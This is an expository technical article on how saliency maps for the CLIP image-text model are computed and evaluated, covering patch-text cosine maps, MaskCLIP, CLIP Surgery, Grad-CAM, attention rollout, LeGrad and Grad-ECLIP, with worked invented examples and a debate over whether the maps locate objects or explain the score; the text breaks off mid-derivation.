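# Saliency Maps for CLIP: How They Are Made, What They Cost and How They Are Tested

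## What CLIP computes and what a saliency map claims about it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Given a photo of a beach and the words "a dog", CLIP returns a single number, which doesn't show which parts of the photo produced it. A saliency map tries to show this with a heat map, laid over the photo, that gives each region a value for its importance to the score. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute these maps, and the results often differ for the same photo and text. Judging between them requires some knowledge of what CLIP computes and what a saliency map is meant to show about that computation.

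### Two encoders and a cosine

CLIP consists of two networks that run separately. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, that is, a list of numbers (512 of them in some versions of CLIP, up to 1,024 in others). The text encoder turns a text, the prompt, into a vector of the same length. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two. With v for the image vector and t for the text vector:

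S(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet and trained both encoders together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows over a billion pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine of the real pairs and lowers the cosine of the others, which is why it is called contrastive. The training objective depends only on how scores compare with one another, so adding the same amount to every score in a batch would leave it unchanged. Training therefore does not fix how high a good score should be, and a matching score of 0.30 does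 not mean a 30 per cent match.

CLIP also classifies by comparison. The user writes one prompt for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and takes the class whose prompt scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes. To obtain probabilities, CLIP multiplies each score by a scale factor, learned in training and capped at 100, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all the results. The scale factor magnifies small differences, so at 100, a prompt that scores 0.03 higher than another is about 20 times as probable. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes, the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 per cent accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photos.

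The wording of the prompt affects CLIP's accuracy. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates raised it by another 3.5. When a classifier uses such an average, a saliency map for one sentence explains a slightly different score from the one used to choose the class.

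### How the image becomes one vector

The network inside the image encoder, called its backbone, is either a convolutional network of the ResNet family or a vision transformer (ViT). Saliency methods depend heavily on which of the two the encoder uses.

A ResNet passes the image through many layers of small filters and ends with a coarse grid. In RN50x16, one of the larger versions, the input measures 384 by 384 pixels and the final grid 12 by 12, with 3,072 channels. The grid can be seen as 3,072 coarse pictures, each responding to something different in the image, or as 144 locations with a vector of 3,072 numbers at each. CLIP combines the locations by attention pooling, where an ordinary ResNet would average them. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) describes this step by step. The average of all locations serves as the query, and each location provides a key and a value. The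 layer weights each value by how well its key matches the query, then adds up the weighted values. A last linear step turns the sum into the image vector. The same layer can also produce an output for each location that can be compared with text. *DenseCLIP* (2021) uses these outputs for tasks such as segmentation, but CLIP's matching score does not use them.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/32 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and ViT-B/16 divides it into a 14 by 14 grid. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds one more, the class token, which does not correspond to any location in the image. ViT-B/32 therefore works on 50 vectors. Each of its 12 layers updates every vector with information from the others, so the class token gradually collects information from the whole image and the patch vectors mix with each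 other. After the last layer, CLIP projects the class token into the space that images and texts share, and the result is the image vector.

CLIP does not use the patch vectors of that last layer to compute the score, although they form a grid over the image as a saliency map does. The patches influence the score only through what they passed to the class token earlier in the network. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues), a method for mapping CLIP's scores, points out that the gradient of the score, meaning its rate of change, is therefore zero at every final vector except the class token, and so it uses the layer before. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the contrastive training did not use the final patch vectors either.

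A further obstacle with both backbones is that the image encoder never receives the prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP has no cross-attention, the kind of layer in which image and text exchange information, and that this separation lets a search system compute its vectors once and store them. CLIP therefore pools an image with the same weights for "a dog" as for "a sofa". The text enters at the final cosine, after all the positions in the image have been pooled into one vector. Making a map for "a dog" requires an additional calculation to trace the text's influence back to those positions, and different calculations yield different maps.

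### What "importance" means

The usual definition of a saliency map predates CLIP. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier's score for one class. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the sizes of the weights would give the ranking directly. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so they approximated it by one close to the given image, using the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel as that pixel's weight. For CLIP, the score is the matching score of one prompt.

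To see what such a map might contain, suppose a photo has four regions: a dog, a frisbee, sand and sky. CLIP gives the whole photo a matching score of 0.30 for the prompt "a dog". Someone then masks one region at a time, reruns CLIP and records the new score.

| Region masked | Matching score for "a dog" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | |
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Frisbee | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Sand | 0.27 | 0.03 |
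| Sky | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The dog affects the score most. The sand comes second, ahead of the frisbee, perhaps because the training data contained many dogs on beaches. Although the sand isn't part of the dog, the score depended on it, so a map that left it blank would be inaccurate.

The four drops add up to 0.13, much less than 0.30, because a cosine does not split into separate contributions from regions. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) also defines importance as the drop in the cosine when a region is masked, but divides each drop by the total. The dog then gets 62 per cent, the sand 23 and the frisbee 15. These percentages make a readable heat map, but they don't show how much the score changed.

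Removing a region also tests something different from changing it slightly. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), a study of image retrieval from long descriptions, gives each pixel the size of its gradient, which measures how much a small change there would alter the similarity. A region can have a large effect when it is removed and almost none when its pixels change slightly, so two maps can give the sand different values without either being wrong, if one shows the effect of removal and the other shows the gradient. Taking only the size of the gradient, as Simonyan and colleagues also did, discards its sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels whose brightening would raise the score from those whose brightening would lower it.

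### Where the dog is, and what the score depended on

People use saliency maps to find out where the named object is in the image and what the matching score depended on. A map has good localisation if its bright area overlaps the position that a human annotator has marked. It is faithful if it correctly shows what the score depended on. In the invented example, a perfect outline of the dog would have excellent localisation but would omit the sand, which had the second-largest influence on the score.

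Researchers have mixed the two questions together from the start. Simonyan and colleagues defined their map by influence on the score, but they also wrote that one could expect the influential pixels to lie where the object is, and they entered the maps in an object-localisation contest. Because the map might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a colour-based segmentation step to spread the highlighted area over the rest of it. This step improves the object's outline but adds no information about what the classifier used.

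*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts a well-known case that shows how far the answers can diverge. About a fifth of the horse photos in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, had a watermark in the lower left corner. A classifier trained on them recognised horses by the watermark and failed when it was removed. A faithful map for that classifier highlights a corner with no horse in it, so comparing the map with an annotator's box around the horse would count it as wrong. *RISE* (2018), which introduced a widely used method based on masking, points out that comparison with human annotations cannot establish whether a map shows the true cause of a decision. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which covers larger models that generate text about images, adds that such comparisons can penalise a map for correctly following the model's hallucinations.

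Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, compared CLIP's text vector with each patch vector and found that the background often matched the prompt better than the object did. They treated this as a defect of explanation, contrary to human perception, and modified the calculation until the maps fell on the objects. But if CLIP relies on backgrounds, a map that shows backgrounds may be right. Zhao and colleagues raise a different doubt, that the features highlighted by such a comparison are not necessarily the ones the prediction used. This doubt applies to the modified maps as well as the originals, even though the modified maps overlap better with the objects.

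### One prompt's score, or the choice between prompts

Since CLIP classifies an image by comparing its scores for different prompts, there is also a choice between explaining a single score and explaining the difference between scores. A map for "a dog" explains the score for that prompt, but not why it was higher than the score for another prompt.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the beach photo scores 0.27 for "a wolf", so that "a dog" leads by 0.03. Masking the sand lowers both scores by 0.03, to 0.24 for the wolf and 0.27 for the dog, so the sand doesn't affect the choice between them. Masking the frisbee leaves the wolf score at 0.27 but lowers the dog score to 0.28, which cuts the dog's lead to 0.01. At a scale factor of 100, the odds in favour of the dog fall from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The map for "a dog" alone ranks the sand above the frisbee, even though the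 frisbee matters more to the choice between dog and wolf.

Simonyan and colleagues kept to a single class's score for a reason they gave in a related experiment, where they generated images to maximise that score. They avoided the softmax probability because it can be raised merely by lowering the scores of the other classes, whereas the single score keeps the focus on the class in question. However, the resulting explanation leaves out the competing classes, even though zero-shot classification chooses a class by comparing its score with theirs.

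The choice of prompt can matter just as much. Agarwal and colleagues computed maps for the correct label when comparing methods, and for the class CLIP predicted when studying its mistakes. A map for the correct label of a misclassified photo shows the support for an answer that CLIP did not give. The map is even less directly related to the decision in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026), part of which tests a separate classifier that works on image vectors and uses no text. A prompt such as "pituitary, medical image" is used only to draw the heat map, and the paper states that the map explains the match between image and prompt and is not a gradient of the classifier's score. A doctor who saw the heat map beside the diagnosis could easily take it for an explanation of the diagnosis.

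### What the maps are for

Much of the interest in these maps comes from the search for spurious cues, features that happen to accompany an object and that a model relies on instead of the object itself. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of the water ouzel, a bird that CLIP identified correctly from the water around it. Accuracy figures would not reveal this, because the answer was right. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted CLIP's errors by whether the map for the predicted class fell mainly on the object or on its surroundings, and attributed 9.1 per cent of the errors on ImageNet to the background. Confusion between similar-looking classes accounted for 46.6 per cent. These figures depend on the maps being faithful to what CLIP used. A method that tended to highlight the object regardless of what CLIP used would push the background share towards zero, even if it localised objects well.

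It helps to check a saliency map's claim with a test that does not depend on the map. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used heat maps that suggested CLIP relied on written text in pictures of trucks, then tested this by inserting a logo into every image. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. This modest loss confirms that the cue highlighted by the maps could harm accuracy.

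Chen and colleagues mention social bias and safe deployment among their motives, since so many other systems build on CLIP. They also want to know why sticking a paper label on an object can lead CLIP to misidentify it. In image search, a developer whose system returns the wrong picture for a detailed description would like to know whether the similarity came from the sign, the colours or the stone wall that the description mentions. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* uses saliency maps to inspect a retrieval model on descriptions of that kind. The prompt may be a whole paragraph, but a single heat map covers all of it. If the wall lights up, the developer cannot tell from the map alone which words caused it.

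## Maps made by comparing each image patch with the text

The most direct way to make a saliency map is to compare the prompt with each patch vector, just as CLIP compares it with the image vector, and colour the image by the results.

### One cosine per patch

Li and colleagues write this map as a formula:

M = N(I(R(Fᵢ Fₜᵀ)))

Fᵢ holds the patch vectors, one per row, after the same final projection that CLIP applies to the class token. Fₜ holds the text vectors, one row per prompt. Every row has length 1, so each entry of their product is the cosine between one patch and one prompt. R arranges the cosines for a prompt in a grid. I interpolates the grid to the size of the image, and N rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. With ViT-B/16, the map starts as 196 cosines, and any detail finer than the 14 by 14 grid comes from the interpolation. For a ResNet, the rows of Fᵢ are the outputs of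 the attention pooling layer at each location.

Making the map takes one forward pass of the image encoder and no backward pass. A map for a second prompt takes only another run of the text encoder and a multiplication. However, N stretches every map to the same range, so a map shows which patches match the prompt best but not how well they match. For example, a map for "a sofa" on the beach photo has a brightest point even if no patch matches "a sofa" well.

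### Bright backgrounds

The plain map often comes out inverted, with the background brighter than the object. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures this with the mean score contrast, which is the average map value inside the annotated object minus the average outside it, averaged over images and classes. If the rescaled map for a photo of a dog on a beach averages 0.40 over the dog and 0.60 over the rest of the photo, the contrast is −20 per cent. A low score on an overlap measure such as IoU doesn't show whether a map is inverted or just poor.

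Li and colleagues (2023) measured this on five versions of CLIP (two ResNets and three vision transformers) with four annotated image collections. All 20 contrasts were negative, ranging from −9.9 to −27.9 per cent.

Other researchers have since found the same thing. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), a study of how to discard image patches in larger models, ranked the 576 patches of ViT-L/14 by their similarity to a text describing one object in the photo, and found that the patches on that object clustered near the bottom. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) compared patches with the vectors of single words instead of whole prompts, and the words for an object again had low cosine similarities with the patches that contained it.

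The simplest fix is to subtract the map from 1, which the 2022 paper calls RCLIP. This necessarily reverses the sign of the contrast, which went from −18.55 to 18.56 on PASCAL VOC with ViT-B/16. *AnchorPrune* (2026) uses the same reversal to choose which patches a vision-language model should keep. With 64 patches kept, one benchmark score rose from 80.2 to 85.8 and another from 56.0 to 56.1. The paper does not claim that CLIP's similarities are always inverted.

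A reversed map gives the most importance to the patches least like the prompt, which makes it a strange explanation of a match. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, use one as a supporting map and acknowledge that it lacks specificity. It dims blank areas and leaves everything else bright, so for "a dog" it would also highlight the frisbee.

### What causes the inversion

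In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues attributed the map's emphasis on the background to pooling. They first replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, whose attention picks out objects much better, but the map still highlighted the background more than the object. They then froze CLIP, added new projection layers and trained these with different kinds of pooling under the same settings. Attention pooling gave a contrast of −13.86 per cent and average pooling −4.11 per cent, while max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each channel, gave 16.67 per cent. They argue that averaging lets object features end up in background positions and background features in object positions, which they call semantic shift.

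The 2023 paper puts the fault in self-attention, the operation by which patch vectors exchange information. It works like attention pooling, except that every patch has its own query:

A = softmax(s · QKᵀ)V

Here s is a scaling factor. Three separately trained layers produce the queries Q, keys K and values V, and nothing in CLIP's training requires a patch to attend to patches showing the same thing. Li and colleagues found that the last-layer attention of the patch with the highest map score went mostly to the wrong kind of region. Replacing the attention in that layer alone raised the contrast on PASCAL Context from −16.73 to 29.13 per cent, without any training.

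That is the more direct evidence about the finished network, because the pooling experiment also trained new layers. But the two accounts are compatible. CLIP isn't trained to make each final patch vector describe its own patch, and much of the information from outside the patch enters in the last attention layer.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a blank background patch has little content of its own, so the network may use its vector to store information about the rest of the image, which the class token then collects. They do not test this explanation.

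If they are right, the bright background doesn't show that CLIP relied on the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports similar evidence from another model, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background, yet masking them did not reduce accuracy, even when up to 70 per cent of the image was masked. At some settings accuracy rose slightly. A map of that model's patch scores would have been wrong about both where the object was and what the classifier needed. CLIP may behave differently, since its training and output are different.

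### MaskCLIP: reading the values

MaskCLIP, the method of *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, skips the mixing in the last attention layer. It starts from the attention pooling of a ResNet. With αᵢ for the attention weight of location i, vᵢ for its value and F for the final linear layer, the image vector is, in a simplified form that ignores the layer's division into parallel heads:

F(Σ αᵢvᵢ) = Σ αᵢF(vᵢ)

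Since F is linear, applying it to each value before the sum gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Every F(vᵢ) therefore lies in the space shared by images and texts, and MaskCLIP compares each one directly with the text. It discards the queries and keys. Training used only the query for the whole image, so nothing made the queries of single locations useful.

*Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training* (Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh, 2022) derives the same result by working out what CLIP would output for a region of one location. The average of one location is that location, so the layer pools two identical copies, each with weight 0.5, and returns the value vector. For vision transformers, the researchers instead give each region its own copy of the class token, which in every layer collects information only from the patches in that region.

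MaskCLIP was tested on segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel. On PASCAL Context, it raised the mean IoU over the classes from 9.0 to 21.7 with ViT-B/16 and from 8.3 to 18.5 with ResNet-50. Two refinements raised the ViT's score to 25.5. One of them smooths the predictions across patches with similar keys, and in one case it wrongly labelled an entire image "horse".

Segmentation scores are only indirect evidence about saliency maps. Segmentation picks the highest-scoring prompt at each pixel, while a saliency map shows how the score for one prompt varies across the image. If a patch of sky scores 0.05 too high for every prompt, the segmentation doesn't change, but that patch is too bright on every saliency map.

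### ECLIP and CLIP Surgery

ECLIP, the main method of the 2022 paper, keeps CLIP's weights frozen and trains a second pair of projections, one for images and one for texts, on 3 million captioned images. Training uses max pooling, guided by DINO's attention so that objects count for more. ECLIP then makes the map by comparing patches with the text through the new projections. On PASCAL VOC with ViT-B/16, the contrast rose from −18.55 to 26.16 per cent. CLIP's recognition accuracy stayed the same because recognition still uses the original projections.

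CLIP Surgery, from the 2023 paper, trains nothing. It begins by replacing the queries and keys with the values:

A = softmax(s · VVᵀ)V

A patch now attends to patches whose values resemble its own, itself included, so information comes mainly from regions with similar content.

Making this change in several layers brought the contrast back down to −7.73 per cent, because each altered layer passed its output to later layers that had not been trained on such input. Li and colleagues therefore left the original network unchanged and added a second path alongside it. From the seventh block on, the second path takes the original network's vectors at each block, applies the new attention to them and adds up the results, without feeding them back into the original network. It also omits the feed-forward layers, which process each vector separately after attention, because measurements of the class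 token suggested that these layers moved it away from the correct text. Putting them back lowered the contrast on PASCAL Context from 34.32 to 32.30 per cent.

The last step removes what the prompts have in common. Li and colleagues noticed that a map for an empty text had bright spots in much the same places as maps for real prompts, so the spots could not depend on the wording. CLIP Surgery multiplies the patch and text vectors entry by entry and averages the products over all the prompts, giving more weight to prompts that match the whole image well. It then subtracts this average from each prompt's product and adds up the entries. The result is the patch's cosine with that prompt minus its weighted average cosine over all the prompts.

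Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that the prompts are "a dog", "a frisbee" and "a sofa". A patch of sky scores 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23, and a patch on the dog scores 0.26, 0.20 and 0.20. Both average 0.22, so subtracting the average reduces the sky patch's value for "a dog" to zero and leaves the dog patch with 0.04. Omitting this step lowered the contrast in the PASCAL Context test from 34.32 to 31.15 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from the altered attention.

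The subtraction also makes the map for "a dog" depend on the other prompts in the list, although the matching score for "a dog" does not depend on them. When there is only one prompt, CLIP Surgery subtracts the result for an empty text instead.

### Keeping the last layer local

Later papers vary this idea, mostly for segmentation. *FarSLIP* (2025), on satellite and aerial images, matches queries with queries, keys with keys or values with values in the last block, and drops the residual connection, which would add the block's input to its output. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) takes the queries and keys from a separate vision model and keeps only CLIP's values. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) feeds the first patch predictions back into the attention, on the grounds that well-placed attention doesn't guarantee a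 well-placed output. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also looks for improvements outside the last layer, in individual attention heads and earlier layers. MaskCLIP's approach remains a standard point of comparison, including in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026).

*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change by letting each patch attend only to itself in the last layer. The class token still attends to all the patches. For each patch, attention therefore adds only the patch's own value to its vector from the previous layer, and the result passes through the feed-forward layer. One forward pass produces both CLIP's normal image vector and patch vectors that the last layer has not mixed together.

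RA-ClipScore maps probabilities rather than raw cosines. For each attribute, it compares a patch with "This is a photo of" the attribute and "This is a photo without" it, converts the two cosines into a probability, and adjusts the result using the attention of earlier layers. Lu and colleagues built the method to evaluate image generators by comparing where attributes appear in real and generated pictures. In one test, they measured how well the whole-image score separated faces with and without an attribute. Removing the patch vectors cut the separation from 2.03 to 1.62 standard deviations for local attributes such as eyeglasses, but only from 1.13 to 1.11 for global attributes. The patch vectors evidently carry local information, although the test did not measure whether the bright patches are in the right place.

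### Locating the object or explaining the score

All these maps may highlight features that were not used to compute the score, an objection raised by Zhao and colleagues. They add that new layers or a changed architecture make the explanation harder to interpret, even when CLIP's parameters are frozen. The objection applies to some methods more than others.

| Map | What it compares with the text | Relation to the matching score |
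|---|---|---|
| Plain map on a ViT | Final patch vectors | The score does not use them |
| MaskCLIP on a ResNet | Values of the last attention layer | The score uses them, with weights that the map omits |
| ECLIP | Final patch vectors through new projections | The score uses neither |
| CLIP Surgery | Vectors from altered attention, less what the prompts share | The score uses the original attention and subtracts nothing |
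| RA-ClipScore | Patch vectors that skip the last mixing step | The score uses the ordinary class token |

MaskCLIP on a ResNet comes closest to the score, but it leaves out the attention weights. If a patch of sand matched "a dog" well but had an attention weight near zero, it would appear bright on the map while contributing almost nothing to the score.

Yu and colleagues show that a patch-by-patch comparison can keep those weights. They split the class token's final vector into each patch's contributions through the last few attention layers, and compare each contribution with the text. This is still an approximation because it leaves out the earlier layers and the feed-forward layers. It also credits each contribution to the patch's position, although the patch vector already contains information from elsewhere in the image.

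One reply to the objection is that finding the object is useful in itself. Someone who wants an outline of the dog doesn't need to know whether CLIP's score depended on the sand. Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh aim to draw a box around whatever a phrase describes, without paying anyone to annotate training images. In CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues pass the brightest points of their maps to the Segment Anything Model, a separate network that turns points into outlines.

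Li and colleagues also present CLIP Surgery as an explanation of the original CLIP, because it uses only CLIP's own parameters. They reject ECLIP-style additions for the same reason. Because the parameters are frozen, whatever the map finds was already in CLIP, but using them in a different calculation can produce a different result. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, for example, applying the subtraction step to the scores for whole images raised average precision at recognising the several objects in each PASCAL Context photo from 47.09 to 52.61 per cent. This improves recognition, but the adjusted scores are no longer the ones CLIP computes.

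## Maps made from gradients, attention and internal features

Comparing each patch with the text doesn't show whether CLIP used that patch. The gradient of the matching score gives some information about this, because it is zero for any feature the score doesn't depend on. Several methods therefore work backwards from the matching score to the features or attention weights inside the image encoder.

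### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional classifiers. It treats the output of a layer as a stack of coarse pictures, one per channel, and adds them up with a weight for each:

wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aᵢⱼ

Hᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wⱼAᵢⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the value of channel j at position i, n is the number of positions and S is the score. Each channel's weight is its gradient averaged over all positions. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so the map shows only positions that push the score up. Suppose one channel has an average gradient of 0.5 and another has −0.2. A position on the dog where these channels have values of 2 and 1 gets 0.8. A position on the sand where they have values of 1 and 3 gets −0.1, which becomes 0.

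For CLIP, S is the matching score, so the prompt influences the map through the gradient. A ResNet already has a suitable grid. In a vision transformer, the patch vectors serve as the grid and their entries as the channels. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the final patch vectors have a gradient of zero, so they would produce a blank map. Zhao and colleagues use the output of the layer before. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) tried Grad-CAM at different layers and kept the one that performed best. *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* takes the features for its gradient maps from the fourth-to-last block.

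*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of such choices, describes a segmentation system that uses the first normalisation layer inside the last block, where the patch vectors can still influence the class token through attention. The system computes gradients from a softmax over several prompts, so its map explains a prompt's score relative to the others, not its score alone. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM on CLIP" may therefore have used different layers and explained different quantities.

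Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps highlighted the named object but also many unrelated points, and concluded that the layer features of a vision transformer don't suit Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, which gives every patch the same channel weights. This loses nothing in a convolutional classifier that ends by averaging all positions, because every position of the last grid has the same gradient. But in CLIP, the class token takes much more from some patches than from others, so a patch that contributed little to the token can still come out bright. CLIP's ResNets also pool by attention, and Zhao and colleagues saw noisy backgrounds there too.

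### Attention rollout and the method of Chefer and colleagues

Attention weights record how much each token takes from every other token in a layer. The simplest map made from them, raw attention, shows the weights of the class token in the last layer. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, combines the weights of all L layers:

R = (I + A⁽ᴸ⁾) · … · (I + A⁽²⁾) · (I + A⁽¹⁾)

Each A is a table of attention weights averaged over the layer's parallel heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection. Multiplying the tables traces attention back through the network. If the class token gives patch 7 a weight of 0.5, and patch 7 gives patch 3 a weight of 0.4 one layer earlier, this route adds 0.2 to the value for patch 3. The class token's row of R becomes the map.

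The prompt appears nowhere in this calculation, so rollout gives the same map for "a dog", "a frisbee" and "a sofa". It also treats all attention as support for the score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, criticise it for failing to separate positive from negative contributions. Their own method weights the attention by the gradient of the score before combining the layers:

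Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā · R

∇A holds the gradient of the score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies ∇A and A entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and the second line updates it once per layer, from first to last. Since R + Ā · R equals (I + Ā) · R, this is rollout with gradient-weighted attention. Suppose a head gives a patch of sand a weight of 0.6 and a patch on the dog 0.2, with gradients of −0.1 and 0.3. The sand has three times the dog's attention weight, but after the gradient weighting it gets 0 and the dog gets 0.06.

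Chefer and colleagues also designed rules for models in which image and text exchange information, but CLIP's encoders are separate and need only this rule. Later papers call the method GAME, GAE, HilaCAM or CheferCAM.

Zhao and colleagues report that rollout and GAME produce confusing maps for CLIP because its softmax gives nearly all the attention to a few tokens. GAME multiplies attention by the gradient, so even a large gradient does little to raise the score of a patch with hardly any attention. For example, an attention weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 2 give 0.002, which is less than the 0.045 from a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.05.

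A map with sparse attention can accurately show that the class token took almost nothing from most patch vectors at that step. But a patch vector in a late layer no longer describes only its own patch. If Yu and colleagues are right that CLIP uses blank patches to store information about the whole image, a bright spot on the sky may correctly show which vector CLIP used and still mislead about which part of the photo mattered. Rollout and GAME try to trace this mixing back through the layers, but they follow only the attention, not the feed-forward layers.

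### LeGrad: the gradient without the attention

LeGrad, by Bousselham and colleagues, uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the map itself. For each layer, it averages the vectors of all tokens and compares the average with the text to get a score. It computes the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention weights and sets negative values to zero. It then averages the gradients over all heads and over all tokens that receive information, which leaves one value for each patch those tokens can attend to. The final map is the average over the layers, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

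LeGrad doesn't multiply the gradient by the attention weight, so sparse attention no longer darkens the map. In the example above, the patch with a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 2 would be brighter. The map then shows which patches would raise the score if they received more attention, and some of these may have contributed very little to the actual score.

LeGrad leaves the network unchanged, but it explains scores that CLIP does not compute, since CLIP never averages all the tokens or scores the intermediate layers.

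### Deriving Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues derive their method, Grad-ECLIP, from CLIP's own matching score. They first published it in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and gave a longer derivation in 2025. It begins in the last block of the image encoder. Let x be the class token's vector as it enters the block, o what the attention layer adds to it, and P all the remaining steps up to the image vector. Then:

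image vector = P(x + o) ≈ P(x) + P(o)

The approximation treats P as linear, although the actual steps include a feed-forward layer and normalisation, which are nonlinear. Since x is itself the sum of an earlier vector and an earlier attention output, the same step applies to every layer. The image vector and the score therefore each become a sum of contributions from all the layers. For images, Zhao and colleagues keep only the last layer's contribution, because adding earlier layers made the maps noisier and gave worse deletion and insertion results.

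The attention output is a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors vᵢ:

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √C)

Here q is the query of the class token, kᵢ the key of patch i and C the number of channels. This is exact when the layer has a single head. CLIP's layers have several (12 in ViT-B/16), each with its own softmax computed from its share of the channels. Zhao and colleagues run the last layer with one head to make their maps.

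They next replace the score by a weighted sum of the channels of o, and choose the weights so that its slope matches the slope of the true score:

S ≈ Σⱼ wⱼoⱼ, with wⱼ = ∂S/∂oⱼ

The weighted sum matches how the score changes near the given image, but not the score itself. The mismatch can be large when the score is a cosine, because making the image vector longer does not change its cosine with the text. If o were the whole image vector, the weighted sum would be zero whatever the score. The map's values can therefore rank patches, but they do not add up to the matching score.

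Putting the expression for o into this sum and changing the order of addition gives one term per patch:

S ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ (Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)

The inner sum measures whether the content of the patch pushes the score up or down, and aᵢ measures how much of that content the class token takes. This could already serve as a map, but Zhao and colleagues found that the sparse softmax made it look just like raw attention. They therefore replace aᵢ with a looser weight λᵢ, the query–key products rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The final formula is:

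Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ)

The table applies both versions to the beach photo, with invented numbers and one patch for each region.

| Patch | q · kᵢ / √C | Softmax weight aᵢ | Rescaled weight λᵢ | Inner sum | Map with softmax | Grad-ECLIP map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 0.934 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Sand | 5 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Frisbee | 4 | 0.017 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
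| Sky | 2 | 0.002 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Only the dog is visible with the softmax weights, while the rescaled weights also show the sand and the frisbee and swap their ranking. Replacing the softmax can therefore change the order of the patches as well as the contrast. The derivation does not require this replacement, since CLIP combines the values with softmax weights.

For a ResNet, Grad-ECLIP uses the attention pooling layer. The derivation needs fewer approximations there because only a linear step separates the layer's output from the image vector.

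### Whether Grad-ECLIP still explains CLIP

The change to a single head matters more than the other approximations because it changes the network that produces the score and its gradient. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave the last attention layer of the image encoder a single head and left all the learned parameters unchanged. Classification accuracy on 10,000 photos from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photos for the ImageNet classes, fell from 55.90 to 2.22 per cent. In a smaller example with two photos and their captions, the altered network scored one mismatched pair higher than either correct pair. Cui and Fan conclude that Grad-ECLIP explains this altered network rather than CLIP.

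Zhao and colleagues visually compared maps made with the original attention heads and maps made with a single head. The original heads responded to different regions, and their maps also highlighted some of the named object's surroundings. The researchers preferred the single head because it kept the map on the object, and suggested that separate heads help CLIP encode context. If so, a map without the surroundings leaves out part of what the score depended on.

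Cui and Fan also show that Grad-ECLIP is closely related to the attention methods. Since o is the sum of the aᵢvᵢ, the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight aᵢ is:

∂S/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼvᵢⱼ

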